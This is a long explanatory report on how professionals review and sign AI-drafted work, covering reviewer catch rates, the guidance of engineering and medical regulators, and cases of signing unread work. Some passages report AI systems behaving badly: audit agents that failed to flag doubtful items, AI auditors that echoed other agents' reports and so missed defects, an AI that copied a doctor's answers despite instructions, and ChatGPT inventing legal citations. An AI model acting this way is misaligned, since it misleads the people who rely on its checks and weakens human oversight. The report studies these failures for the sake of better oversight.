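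None of these experiments counted how many faulty AI drafts an auditor would sign, but *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows what kinds of errors a reviewer would have to find. It had auditors compare audit files written by AI agents with files written by people. In some of the AI files, the agent had inserted figures into a table without considering how they affected the column total, which a reviewer can discover by adding up the column. In others, the agent had checked customers' payments against a report prepared by the client instead of a bank statement. Such a file looks finished because the amounts match and the reference is there, so the reviewer has to notice that the evidence comes from the company under audit. Agents also tended not to leave items open, so reviewers could not count on them to flag doubtful ones.

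There seems to be no comparable published trial of engineers reviewing AI-drafted designs. The evidence on their use of older software comes from the failures at Hartford and Sleipner, which are little help in estimating how often engineers catch a program's errors.

### Counting the errors that escape

If a machine produces N outputs, a share p of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, then:

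Errors that escape = N × p × (1 − c)

For the Swedish ECGs, this is 988 × 0.09 × 0.4, or about 36. The formula also shows what happens when a better machine makes its reviewer less alert. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors when 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, but only 20 per cent when 0.1 per cent are:

| | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
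| Errors made | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors that escape | 40 | 8 |
| Review time per error caught, at 10 minutes an output | 28 hours | 833 hours |

The public is better off with the more accurate machine, even though its reviewer misses four errors in five. But reviewing 10,000 outputs at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and the reviewer finds two of the ten errors. That could be worth paying for if each error might cause a roof to collapse, but it would be a waste if each were a $200 overpayment.

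The two catch rates are only an illustration, but there is good evidence that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

Part of the reason is that warning signs become less reliable as errors get rarer. Suppose some oddity, such as an unusually thin wall, appears in 80 per cent of faulty designs and 5 per cent of sound ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 designs are faulty, 800 faulty and 450 sound designs have the oddity, so 64 per cent of the designs with it are faulty. If only 10 are faulty, 8 faulty and about 500 sound designs have it. An engineer who investigated the oddity would then find nothing wrong more than 98 per cent of the time, and would soon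 stop. She would let through most of the faulty designs, though she would still be right about nearly every design.

People also have other work to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide their attention. People give less attention to a task that never seems to go wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, saw this in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, so their reduced effort did not mean they trusted the AI too much.

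Reviewers who miss a rare error seldom find out. A doctor who approves an incorrect ECG reading may never see the patient again, and a badly designed roof can stand for years. Reviewers get little practice at recognising such errors and may not realise they need more.

### What a clean sample can prove

Even if a firm's reviewers find nothing wrong in the last 300 outputs of its AI system, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 100 errors in the next 10,000 outputs. If n outputs contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the firm would need about 3,000 outputs without an error.

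This assumes that the reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only a share c, the limit rises to about 3/(n × c). With 300 clean outputs and reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent. If they catch 20 per cent, it could be as high as 5 per cent. A firm could therefore see 300 drafts pass without correction because the AI system is very good or because its reviewers are inattentive.

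To tell these apart, the firm has to measure c, the reviewer's catch rate. It can mix drafts with known errors into ordinary work without telling reviewers which they are. If it plants 50 errors and a reviewer finds 30, the catch rate is about 60 per cent for errors of that kind. Airport security uses the same method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also gives reviewers more mistakes to find, which should keep them more alert. The firm must keep track of the planted errors so that it can remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a client.

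### How many outputs can one person sign?

The medical trials give some idea of how long a careful decision takes. Doctors who still thought about each case saved little time by using AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, they spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they answered first. At those speeds, a doctor would get through 45 or 41 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors averaged 519 seconds a case with a language model and 565 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

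A firm that buys an AI system to triple its output needs much larger time savings. If one doctor had to sign 135 such cases a day, each would get about three and a half minutes. That is not enough time to work through the case, so the doctor would mostly judge whether the answer looked right. None of these trials varied the time allowed, so nobody knows how fast the catch rate would fall with less time per case. The limit on cervical smears is unusual because it sets a minimum average time.

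Simple images take less time to read, but AI can slow the reader there too. In the Nottingham study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram without AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. At those speeds, a reader would finish about 1,150 mammograms in eight hours without marks, or 850 with four or more on each. A supplier that marks more spots to reduce missed cancers also adds to the reader's work.

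### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, compared with 40 per cent for one reviewer alone.

The calculation fails if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 are of a kind that neither can see. Each reviewer still catches 60, but all of them come from the other 70, so each misses 10 of those. If they miss them independently, both miss 70 × (10/70)², or about 1.4. Adding the 30 that neither could see gives about 31 escaped errors, nearly twice as many as the simple formula predicts. In general, if s is the share that neither can see and d is the share of the remaining errors that each catches:

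Share that escapes = s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)²

Two engineers trained to make the same simplification share a blind spot of this kind. So do two reviewers who look at the same AI marks or accept the same summary of the facts. If both reviewers catch exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 40 errors go uncaught.

Using one AI system to check another is inexpensive, but this is also the kind of check where shared blind spots are most likely. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested language models as auditors of work done by a chain of AI agents. When the work contained a defect, the auditor reported one only about 40 per cent of the time. When the work was sound but an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor reported a defect in 35 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 75 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. In nearly 8,000 sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm, it correctly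 reported no defects. Together, these results suggest that the auditor mostly repeated the agents' own reports. Both models were small, and stronger ones may check better.

The checker also needs to work without seeing the answer it is checking. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI was given the doctor's answers with 29 in which it was not. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 per cent of the cases where it was given them and 3 per cent of the others. This happened even when the researchers told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A sensible precaution would be to apply the British ban on designers and checkers exchanging calculation sheets, by giving the second system the facts of the job but not the first system's draft.

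People may be less deferential to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person. The final decisions were still less accurate with the AI, 80.8 against 85.0 per cent, because it raised more false alarms. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a person or from AI. A senior engineer can make much the same error when signing a junior's mistaken design.

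### Ways to improve review

Training alone did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Explanations are not dependable either, because they can make people rely on AI too much, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They do help when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. So a page number that leads straight to the relevant clause is more useful to a signer than three paragraphs of reasoning.

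The same research favours making people decide before they see the machine's answer. Everett and colleagues found no overall gain from this, and doctors who answered first did 8.9 points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so doctors who deferred to it tended to score well. Deciding first is meant to help when the machine is wrong, and an average score can hide that benefit. It is not enough by itself, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all decided first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed. It does leave a record of the signer's first judgement, so a firm can count how often the AI changes the signer's mind and check whether the changes were improvements.

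A more recent trial tested ways to direct doctors' attention to doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings from three other language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial doesn't show which of the two additions helped.

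The traffic light is more promising because it shows reviewers where to spend time. But half the answers in the trial were wrong, so a red light was likely to be right. If only one answer in a thousand were wrong, even a good light would mostly flag sound answers, as happened with the thin walls, and reviewers might learn to ignore it.

### When review adds only a name

Item review is most useful when the signer can work out part of the answer without relying on the draft. At Sleipner, an engineer could have checked the two corner forces against the total load in a minute. A firm can require that check on every design, suspicious or not, so the check's catch rate need not fall as errors get rarer. Software can run it too. But each check finds only the errors it was built to find, and comparing forces with loads won't show that a different kind of structure would have been safer. To judge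 such choices, the signer has to redo some of the design thinking, which takes time the AI was supposed to save.

Review is also worthwhile when errors are frequent, as in the Swedish clinics, or when a single error could kill people. It adds little beyond a signature when the signer sees only the finished output, has a few minutes or less to check it, and works for a firm that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch. More time would not always help, because a truss engineer who never sees the building's plans cannot tell that a load is in the wrong place, even if he spends an hour on the drawing instead of 72 seconds.

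## What must a licensee do before signing AI-made work?

Reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, so the protection a signature gives depends on what the signer does with the draft before signing. Regulators have made few new rules for signing AI-made work. Most have explained how their existing rules apply, and their expectations range from licensees reviewing AI output as they would the output of any other software to being able to produce the same work without AI.

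### What engineering regulators ask for

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025, and its text appears in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to the state's licensees. Under the statement, engineers must make "independent checks" of AI output before using it, should be able to show the methods, data and assumptions behind it, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. Idaho's board had noticed more engineers across the country using AI to generate plans and technical analyses, but it told licensees that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule. NCEES's *Policy Manual* (2025) lists the statement with its other position statements, which are separate from the model law. NCEES left member boards to write specific guidelines or rules.

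Texas decided that it needed no new rules for AI. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI a tool that engineers may use if they review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles. The board tied each of its cautions to an existing rule on sealing, competence or confidentiality.

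Alberta's regulator, APEGA, went no further than Texas. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) advises engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. The engineer must still authenticate the finished work under a separate practice standard. The comparison with a lookup table overstates AI's reliability. Unlike a printed table of beam strengths, a language model can give different answers to the same question, and nobody has checked those answers before the engineer sees them.

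The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) has the most demanding test. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, engineers must control all the data that goes into the AI and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They should use only data they have verified, and record the inputs, the outputs and how they validated them. The guidelines interpret a binding rule in the North Carolina Administrative Code, which requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the work but doesn't require them to reproduce it. To discipline an engineer who failed the reproduction test, the board would probably have to show that the failure also broke the rule.

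PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, sets out the most detailed steps. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. PEGNL accepts that full testing may be impractical for a language model whose workings nobody can inspect, and expects closer human review instead. Engineers must also verify the output by traditional methods or professional judgement, and record which version of the tool they used and what it did. PEGNL warns that ignoring its guidelines "could lead to discipline", and its complaints committee will consider evidence of these steps, so in practice the guideline may work much like a rule.

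| Regulator | Force of the text | Main expectation |
|---|---|---|
| NCEES statement, as sent out by Idaho | Advice | Independent checks and documented assumptions |
| Texas | Advice on binding rules | Review of the output |
| Alberta | Advice, with a separate standard on authentication | The same care as with other software |
| North Carolina | Advice on a binding rule | Ability to reproduce the output without AI |
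| Newfoundland and Labrador | Guideline that the regulator can use in discipline | Independent verification, tool testing, records |

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) gives similar advice, describing AI outputs as "preliminary inputs requiring verification" and sign-off as a personal responsibility that engineers cannot delegate to a tool. None of the five North American texts limits how much AI-made work one engineer may seal, unlike the federal rules, which limit the number of smears a screener may examine.

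### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's ethics board applied its code to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five opinions that the newsletter PR PE Matters (2025) announced in September 2025. An environmental engineer had good technical skills but little confidence in writing. A client wanted a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant, and plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site the engineer had monitored for over a year. The engineer's mentor, who used to review such drafts, had retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, with a drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to the engineer.

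For the report, the engineer entered the client's information, refined the prompts and received a draft. The engineer then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched online to make sure the wording was original, and made small changes. The engineer sealed the report, which was labelled a draft, without mentioning AI. The client thought it read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied.

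The plans got only a cursory review and a few adjustments for the site. The client found inconsistent dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board concluded that using AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer kept direction and control of the report by checking it thoroughly, but uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. The board treated the upload as public disclosure because the software was open-source. That reasoning is doubtful as a general rule, since a firm can run open-source software on its own computers without sending data to anyone.

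The board found the engineer's conduct unethical because the engineer had not maintained responsible charge over the AI tool and its output before sealing the plans. It did not object to the use of AI itself. It compared the correct use of AI to directing an engineering intern, in which the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, then questions the recommendations until satisfied that the solution meets professional standards.

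The board's reasoning on disclosure does not match its conclusion. Its discussion said that AI had shaped the documents so much that the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted telling the client. But the board concluded that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract required it, and only encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion is the safer guide to the board's position because that is where the board answered the question it had posed.

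An engineer in Newfoundland and Labrador could not rely on that conclusion, because PEGNL requires disclosure whenever AI materially influences the work. Disclosure is also better justified as a warning to the client than as credit to a program. A client who knows a machine drafted the plans has a reason to look for missing safety features, although the client should not have to find them.

### Is it enough to review a finished draft?

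The opinion also leaves open the more basic question of whether even a thorough review of a finished AI draft is enough. The ethics board accepted an AI-drafted report because the engineer had reviewed it thoroughly. But in criticising the plans, it quoted NSPE's strict definition of responsible charge, which rules out merely reviewing finished documents and might apply to AI drafts too.

On a lenient reading, using AI is like delegating to an intern. Engineers have always let juniors work alone and then checked the result, and no one would call that plan stamping. By the same reasoning, an engineer who chooses the inputs, sets the constraints and sends a draft back for changes is taking part in its development. The definition excludes only people who review without any such involvement. NSPE's ethics board has also treated the definition as stricter than its ordinary test. In footnotes,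 NSPE's *BER Case 20-02* says the definition "goes further", and its *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping* calls it "one current definition". On this reading, the engineer's mistake was checking the plans only cursorily, and a thorough check would have been enough.

A strict reading relies on the differences between an intern and a program. An intern works for days or weeks, and the engineer can see half-finished work and answer questions along the way. An AI system can return a complete design in minutes, so there may be no work in progress to supervise. Stacey Smith's questions about responsible charge, which Tripp reprinted, include whether the engineer set the parameters and spent enough time "during work performance" to understand the details. An engineer can set the parameters for a machine, but the second question is harder to answer when the machine finishes before the engineer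 starts reading. The ethics board wrote that AI cannot replicate the critical discussions and mentoring that supervision involves. On this reading, the engineer's mistake was letting the program make the design decisions, and checking the work afterwards would not correct it.

The board did not say so explicitly, but the two halves of its opinion are consistent if the test is who made the engineering decisions. The report's introduction summarised what a chemical is and how people use it, and the engineer could check those facts against journals. The plans contained choices about dimensions and safety features, and the engineer had not thought most of them through.

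It also leaves the hard case of an engineer who asks an AI system to design the three-metre retaining wall from the earlier examples, then spends a week testing every choice and can defend them all. She could ethically seal the design under Case 90-6, which requires a detailed check, but probably not under NSPE's definition. The board found that the engineer in Case 24-2 had violated licensing law, but that law comes from the states, and their definitions differ. California would probably accept her seal and North Carolina would probably reject it, as they would if a human designer had done the work. Minnesota has a third test, which the state says identifies the person "whose professional skill and judgment are embodied in the document". She could argue that her judgement entered the design when she tested and accepted each choice, but a board could answer that the AI system had already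 made those choices.

NCEES has considered a new description of what a seal means, though without addressing this dispute. A motion in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for its August meeting, would have a committee amend the model law so that a seal represents that the engineer is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The change was presented as a clarification, but the wording could matter if states adopted it, because control of a document might be easier to show than control of the work that led to it. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) reports that the society's AI working group is gathering views on gaps in current practice.

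Engineers need not wait for an answer, because they can create work in progress by giving the AI one stage at a time. For the retaining wall, the engineer could first settle the soil properties, the loads and the type of wall herself. She could then have the AI calculate the dimensions, and check them herself before asking for the reinforcement and drawings. This takes longer than a single request, but it gives her decisions to make and records to show a board. She would also find an early mistake, such as a wrong load, before the AI had built 50 pages on it.

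### Doctors' reasons and records

Medical boards have focused more on whether the doctor can justify the decision than on when the doctor gets involved. The main text is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted as guidance for state boards. It holds the doctor responsible for the use of AI and calls for more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine.

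A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Suppose an AI system recommends a brain scan for a patient with headaches, and the doctor orders the scan, which finds a treatable tumour. If the doctor had no other reason to order it, the decision might still fall below the standard of care, because the FSMB applies that standard "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who rejects an AI recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

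FSMB's expectations could push a busy doctor towards agreeing with the AI. The record must show how the doctor used the AI's result whether or not they followed it, but FSMB asks specifically for written reasons only when they depart from it. Requiring a sentence of explanation either way would remove that difference.

FSMB does not want boards to ban systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, but it expects doctors to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how such a system reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Doctors can realistically justify their decision by pointing to the system's tested accuracy and the patient's other results. Requiring them to interpret how the system reached its output invites guesswork, because a plausible account of how it read an image may have little to do with what it actually did.

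Doctors must also review records that AI writes for them, such as consultation notes. Inadequate records were a basis for 6 per cent of state medical boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before most doctors had such tools.

Some state boards have adopted their own versions. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025) allows AI to support a clinician's reasoning but not replace it, and requires clinicians to tell patients when they use it. Violations can lead to penalties from a letter of concern to loss of the licence. Like North Carolina's guidelines, the policy rests on a binding law, in this case the state's Medical Practice Act.

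A few legislatures have gone further by passing laws specifically on AI. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care that year, but only a small fraction had become law by August. One that had, Texas's S.B. 1188, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient and review all the records created with it. Texas doctors must review AI-made records under a statute that names AI, while Texas engineers' duty comes from general rules that the engineering board has applied to AI.

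Other laws concern insurers that refuse to pay for treatment. Under Arizona's H.B. 2175, a health plan's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgement. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits only denials based solely on an AI algorithm, which allows a much lighter review. Texas's S.B. 815 prohibits automated systems from making these denials, even in part. All three protect patients against wrongful refusals, but none requires a doctor to read every approval. This is sensible because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money.

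Illinois's H.B. 1806, signed in August 2025, bars therapists from using AI treatment plans that no licensed professional has reviewed and approved. It does not apply to physicians. Virginia's governor vetoed a broader bill on high-risk AI.

### What engineering firms do

Less is known about how engineers meet these expectations. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association of consulting engineers, interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They included firm leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers, software suppliers and licensing officials. The study was not meant to measure how common any practice is, and much of it consists of recommendations to firms.

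The interviewees agreed that engineers remain responsible for AI-assisted work but differed on how they should meet that responsibility. Several compared AI to structural analysis software, whose results engineers have always had to validate. On this view, a good check at the end could be enough. The licensing officials disagreed, because they wanted engineers to be involved throughout the work and to know enough to evaluate the analysis independently.

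Some firms may not know which work needs checking. Participants described employees using public AI tools without their managers' knowledge, and some building their own tools and AI agents for projects. Firms often have little experience testing and maintaining such tools. North Carolina's board expects engineers to control the data going into an AI system, but an engineer cannot do this if a junior colleague has used one without telling her. She might also review a calculation less carefully because she believes a trusted colleague did it by hand.

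Participants also generally opposed recording every exchange with an AI system. They preferred to document why the engineer accepted or rejected a result, which is more useful in court than hundreds of prompts. But regulators in North Carolina and in Newfoundland and Labrador also expect records of inputs or sources, so a firm that kept only its engineers' reasons could fall short of their guidance, even if those reasons explained the design well.

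Public clients told ACEC's researchers that they cared much more about accuracy than about whether a firm used AI. Some have nevertheless begun adding contract clauses on AI disclosure, prior approval or limits on sensitive projects. Under Case 24-2, disclosure is recommended, but such a clause makes it an obligation.

### Reproducing a 200-page design

North Carolina's reproduction test could reduce or cancel the time saved by using AI, depending on what an engineer has to do to meet it.

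Suppose engineers using ordinary software take 400 hours to produce a structural design for a mid-sized building, with 200 pages of calculations, drawings and specifications. They spend 60 hours choosing the structure, loads and design criteria, 140 on analysis and calculations, 160 on drawings and specifications, and 40 on checking. Now suppose an AI system produces the whole package instead, and running it takes 10 hours of an engineer's time. These hours are illustrative, and the split would vary by project.

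| What the engineer does | Hours, including 10 to run the AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each page once, at 5 minutes a page | 27 | 373 |
| Makes the main decisions first, redoes a fifth of the calculations and does the usual checking | 138 | 262 |
| Redoes all the decisions and calculations, and does the usual checking | 250 | 150 |
| Redoes everything | 410 | None |

No regulator's text requires the last option. North Carolina asks only that engineers be capable of reproducing the output. They could not reproduce it exactly, because two competent engineers would never write the same 200 pages. A sensible board would ask whether the engineer could reach a sound design for the same building with ordinary software, and whether her calculations would confirm the AI's.

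The third option resembles Alabama's rule for an engineer who takes over a colleague's design. The engineer must redo the engineering but can keep the drafting if it is accurate. In this example, the third option would still save more than a third of the time, because drawings and specifications take the most time. On a small job with few drawings, it might save almost none.

The second option probably meets the requirements in Texas and Alberta, and could meet North Carolina's if the engineer directed the AI stage by stage. Its weakness is that she redoes only a fifth of the calculations. If she picked them at random, she would miss a single faulty calculation four times out of five. She would do better to choose the parts whose failure could bring down the building, and to add quick checks of the whole, such as comparing the total load on the foundations with the weight of everything above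 them. The estimated hours also hold only if she finds nothing wrong. A serious error would force her to extend the check, and several would take her close to the third option.

Reading every page is the fastest way to check AI-made work, but it gives the least protection. A reader might notice a missing drawing or an odd dimension, but would have no independent figure to compare with a wrong load. An engineer who had designed twenty similar buildings could truthfully say that she was capable of reproducing the work, as North Carolina requires, even if she had only read it. But the state also requires her to direct the work as it develops and to validate the results, so reading alone would not be enough.

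The reproduction test therefore mainly tests competence. It would exclude the chemical engineer with the highway CD-ROM in Case 98-3, who could not have designed a road without it. It does much less about a competent engineer who is in a hurry. A board could enforce the test by giving the engineer a page of the design and asking her to rework the result, much as California questions engineers about their decisions.

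The test could also exclude some good designs. An AI system might compare 10,000 arrangements of beams and find one that uses 15 per cent less steel. An engineer might never have found that arrangement herself, but she could check with ordinary software that it carries the loads and meets the building code. Under a strict reading of North Carolina's guidelines, she might not be able to seal the design, because she could not have produced it without AI. PEGNL's examples of good practice include a similar use, in which AI optimises an engineer's own design and the engineer verifies the result by hand. Asking whether an engineer can verify the design independently would protect the public just as well, provided that she chose the loads and criteria herself.

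## What happens when signed work was wrong or never read?

Licensing boards and courts seldom learn how a licensee checked work until somebody complains or gets hurt. The clearest cases so far involve people who signed work they had not looked at. Other people, not AI, had drafted most of that work, but a licensee who signs an AI draft without reading it breaks much the same rules.

### Signing without looking

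Ellis (2025), in *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, classified the Texas engineering board's disciplinary decisions of 2024 and 2025 for a company that sells ethics courses. The most common offence, with 8 of 31 violations, was sealing documents that the engineer had neither prepared nor directly supervised. Fines across all offences ran from $500 to $5,000, often with a reprimand or a compulsory ethics course. The board suspended four licences and revoked two. Ellis counts only 23 engineers and firms, so the totals don't quite match and the shares are approximate.

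Fines of that size do little to deter anyone who seals drawings in bulk. One engineer on the truss forum had turned down a fee of $20 a drawing. At that rate, sealing 250 drawings would cover the largest fine, and truss engineers reportedly seal more than that in a day. Losing the licence is a much bigger threat, but the board seldom imposed that penalty.

Licensing boards are harsher when people die. In July 1981 two walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineers had designed both walkways to hang from the same long rods, so that each walkway's beams carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one's beams and doubled the load on the upper beams' connections. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings without recalculating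 the connections. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but a Missouri appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988. An engineer who argued that firms customarily leave a detail to AI could expect a similar ruling.

Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist, ran an Atlanta company that interpreted scans for hospitals. For many scans, technicians without medical licences looked at the images and drafted reports that went out under Reddy's electronic signature, though he had not opened the images. In 2011 a federal jury convicted him of fraud and obstruction of justice, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. The hospitals had paid for a doctor's reading, so the offence did not depend on whether any particular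 report was wrong. A radiologist who billed for interpreting scans but only signed AI drafts would run the same risk.

In May 2024 the SEC accused the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of ignoring auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied the previous year's audit papers and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that Borgers and a second reviewer never gave. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies. Someone who read only the finished file would have seen evidence of an independent check. An AI system could produce such a file far more easily than Borgers's staff did, with different wording for each client.

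### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The doctors at the health insurer Cigna worked with software, so their case is closer to AI-drafted work. A program called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that the company would not pay for. A company doctor then signed the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at the average speed.

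The system let doctors sign without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna said it built the system to speed up the approval of claims for certain routine screenings, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. The same article describes Cigna's time targets for other decisions, such as four minutes for approving expensive treatment in advance, which doctors complained was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 60,000 denials would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

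Cigna's practice continued even though many states already required company doctors to review claims before denying them on medical grounds. California has since adopted a more specific rule. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer cannot leave that decision to an AI tool. The duty to consider the patient's circumstances is the useful part, because licensed doctors had signed Cigna's denials too. But California sets no minimum review time, unlike the federal rules for cervical smears, so a regulator would still need the insurer's own records to show that nobody had read the file. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called on health plans to disclose whether a qualified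 doctor had reviewed each decision, and said it would press for audits whenever a plan made significant changes to its AI models.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and others sued in Connecticut. At the end of March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case proceed but dismissed six patients' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied their benefits, allowing them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and both groups of patients had agreed to share interviews of its witnesses, according to the parties' court filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026). The suits are against Cigna companies, so neither will decide whether the doctors who signed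 should keep their licences.

Stored records exposed the signers in all three cases. Reddy's company had logs of who had opened which images, Borgers's staff left copied papers, and Cigna timed its doctors. AI drafting also leaves logs, so a board investigating an AI-made design could ask when the draft arrived and when the engineer sealed it. If the engineer sealed two hundred pages four minutes after they arrived, the logs would show that the engineer had not properly reviewed them, and the board would not need to debate responsible charge.

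### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have had the most public trouble with unread AI work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about invented citations or similar AI errors, and the list has kept growing. Many of the people who made these errors were representing themselves.

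Judges usually respond with a warning, an order to pay the other side's costs or a fine of a few thousand dollars, but some have gone further. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama thought fines were not working, so she removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the licensing authorities. Two months later a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an appeal in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were false.

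The number of cases depends a lot on how easily people can discover the offence. An opposing lawyer is paid to look up every citation and can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist. The judge can then impose a penalty in the same proceedings. No opposing party checks a sealed drawing. A building official may check it against the code, but a wrong load looks no different from a correct one, and the consequences might not appear for decades.

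That difference matters when asking whether any board has yet punished an engineer, accountant or doctor over AI-made work. None seems to have published such a decision, but boards don't publish every case, and a board that punished an engineer for sealing an AI design might record it as improper use of the seal. Ellis's categories, for instance, cover the offence but not how the drawing was produced.

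In the nearest case in accounting, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to repay part of its fee for a government report worth about A$440,000, after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge. The firm disclosed in a revised version that it had used generative AI. The report was consulting work, which needs no licence, so the client had to rely on its contract for a remedy.

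### When careful people rely on a tool

A professional who read the draft and missed the error may have done nothing wrong. In a negligence claim, courts judge reliance on a tool by the ordinary standard of care. They are likely to look at whether the tool suited the job, whether the professional used it within its known limits, and how others in the field would have checked the result. The lawyers and insurers the ACEC Research Institute interviewed took this view of engineering. They thought an invented figure becomes a legal problem only when it influences a decision without proper review.

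The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for doctors in the journal *JAMA* in 2019. Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of a cancer drug, which may be the usual dose or an unusual one. Four combinations end with harm to the patient:

| AI recommends | Was it right for this patient? | Doctor | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Yes | Gives another dose | Yes |
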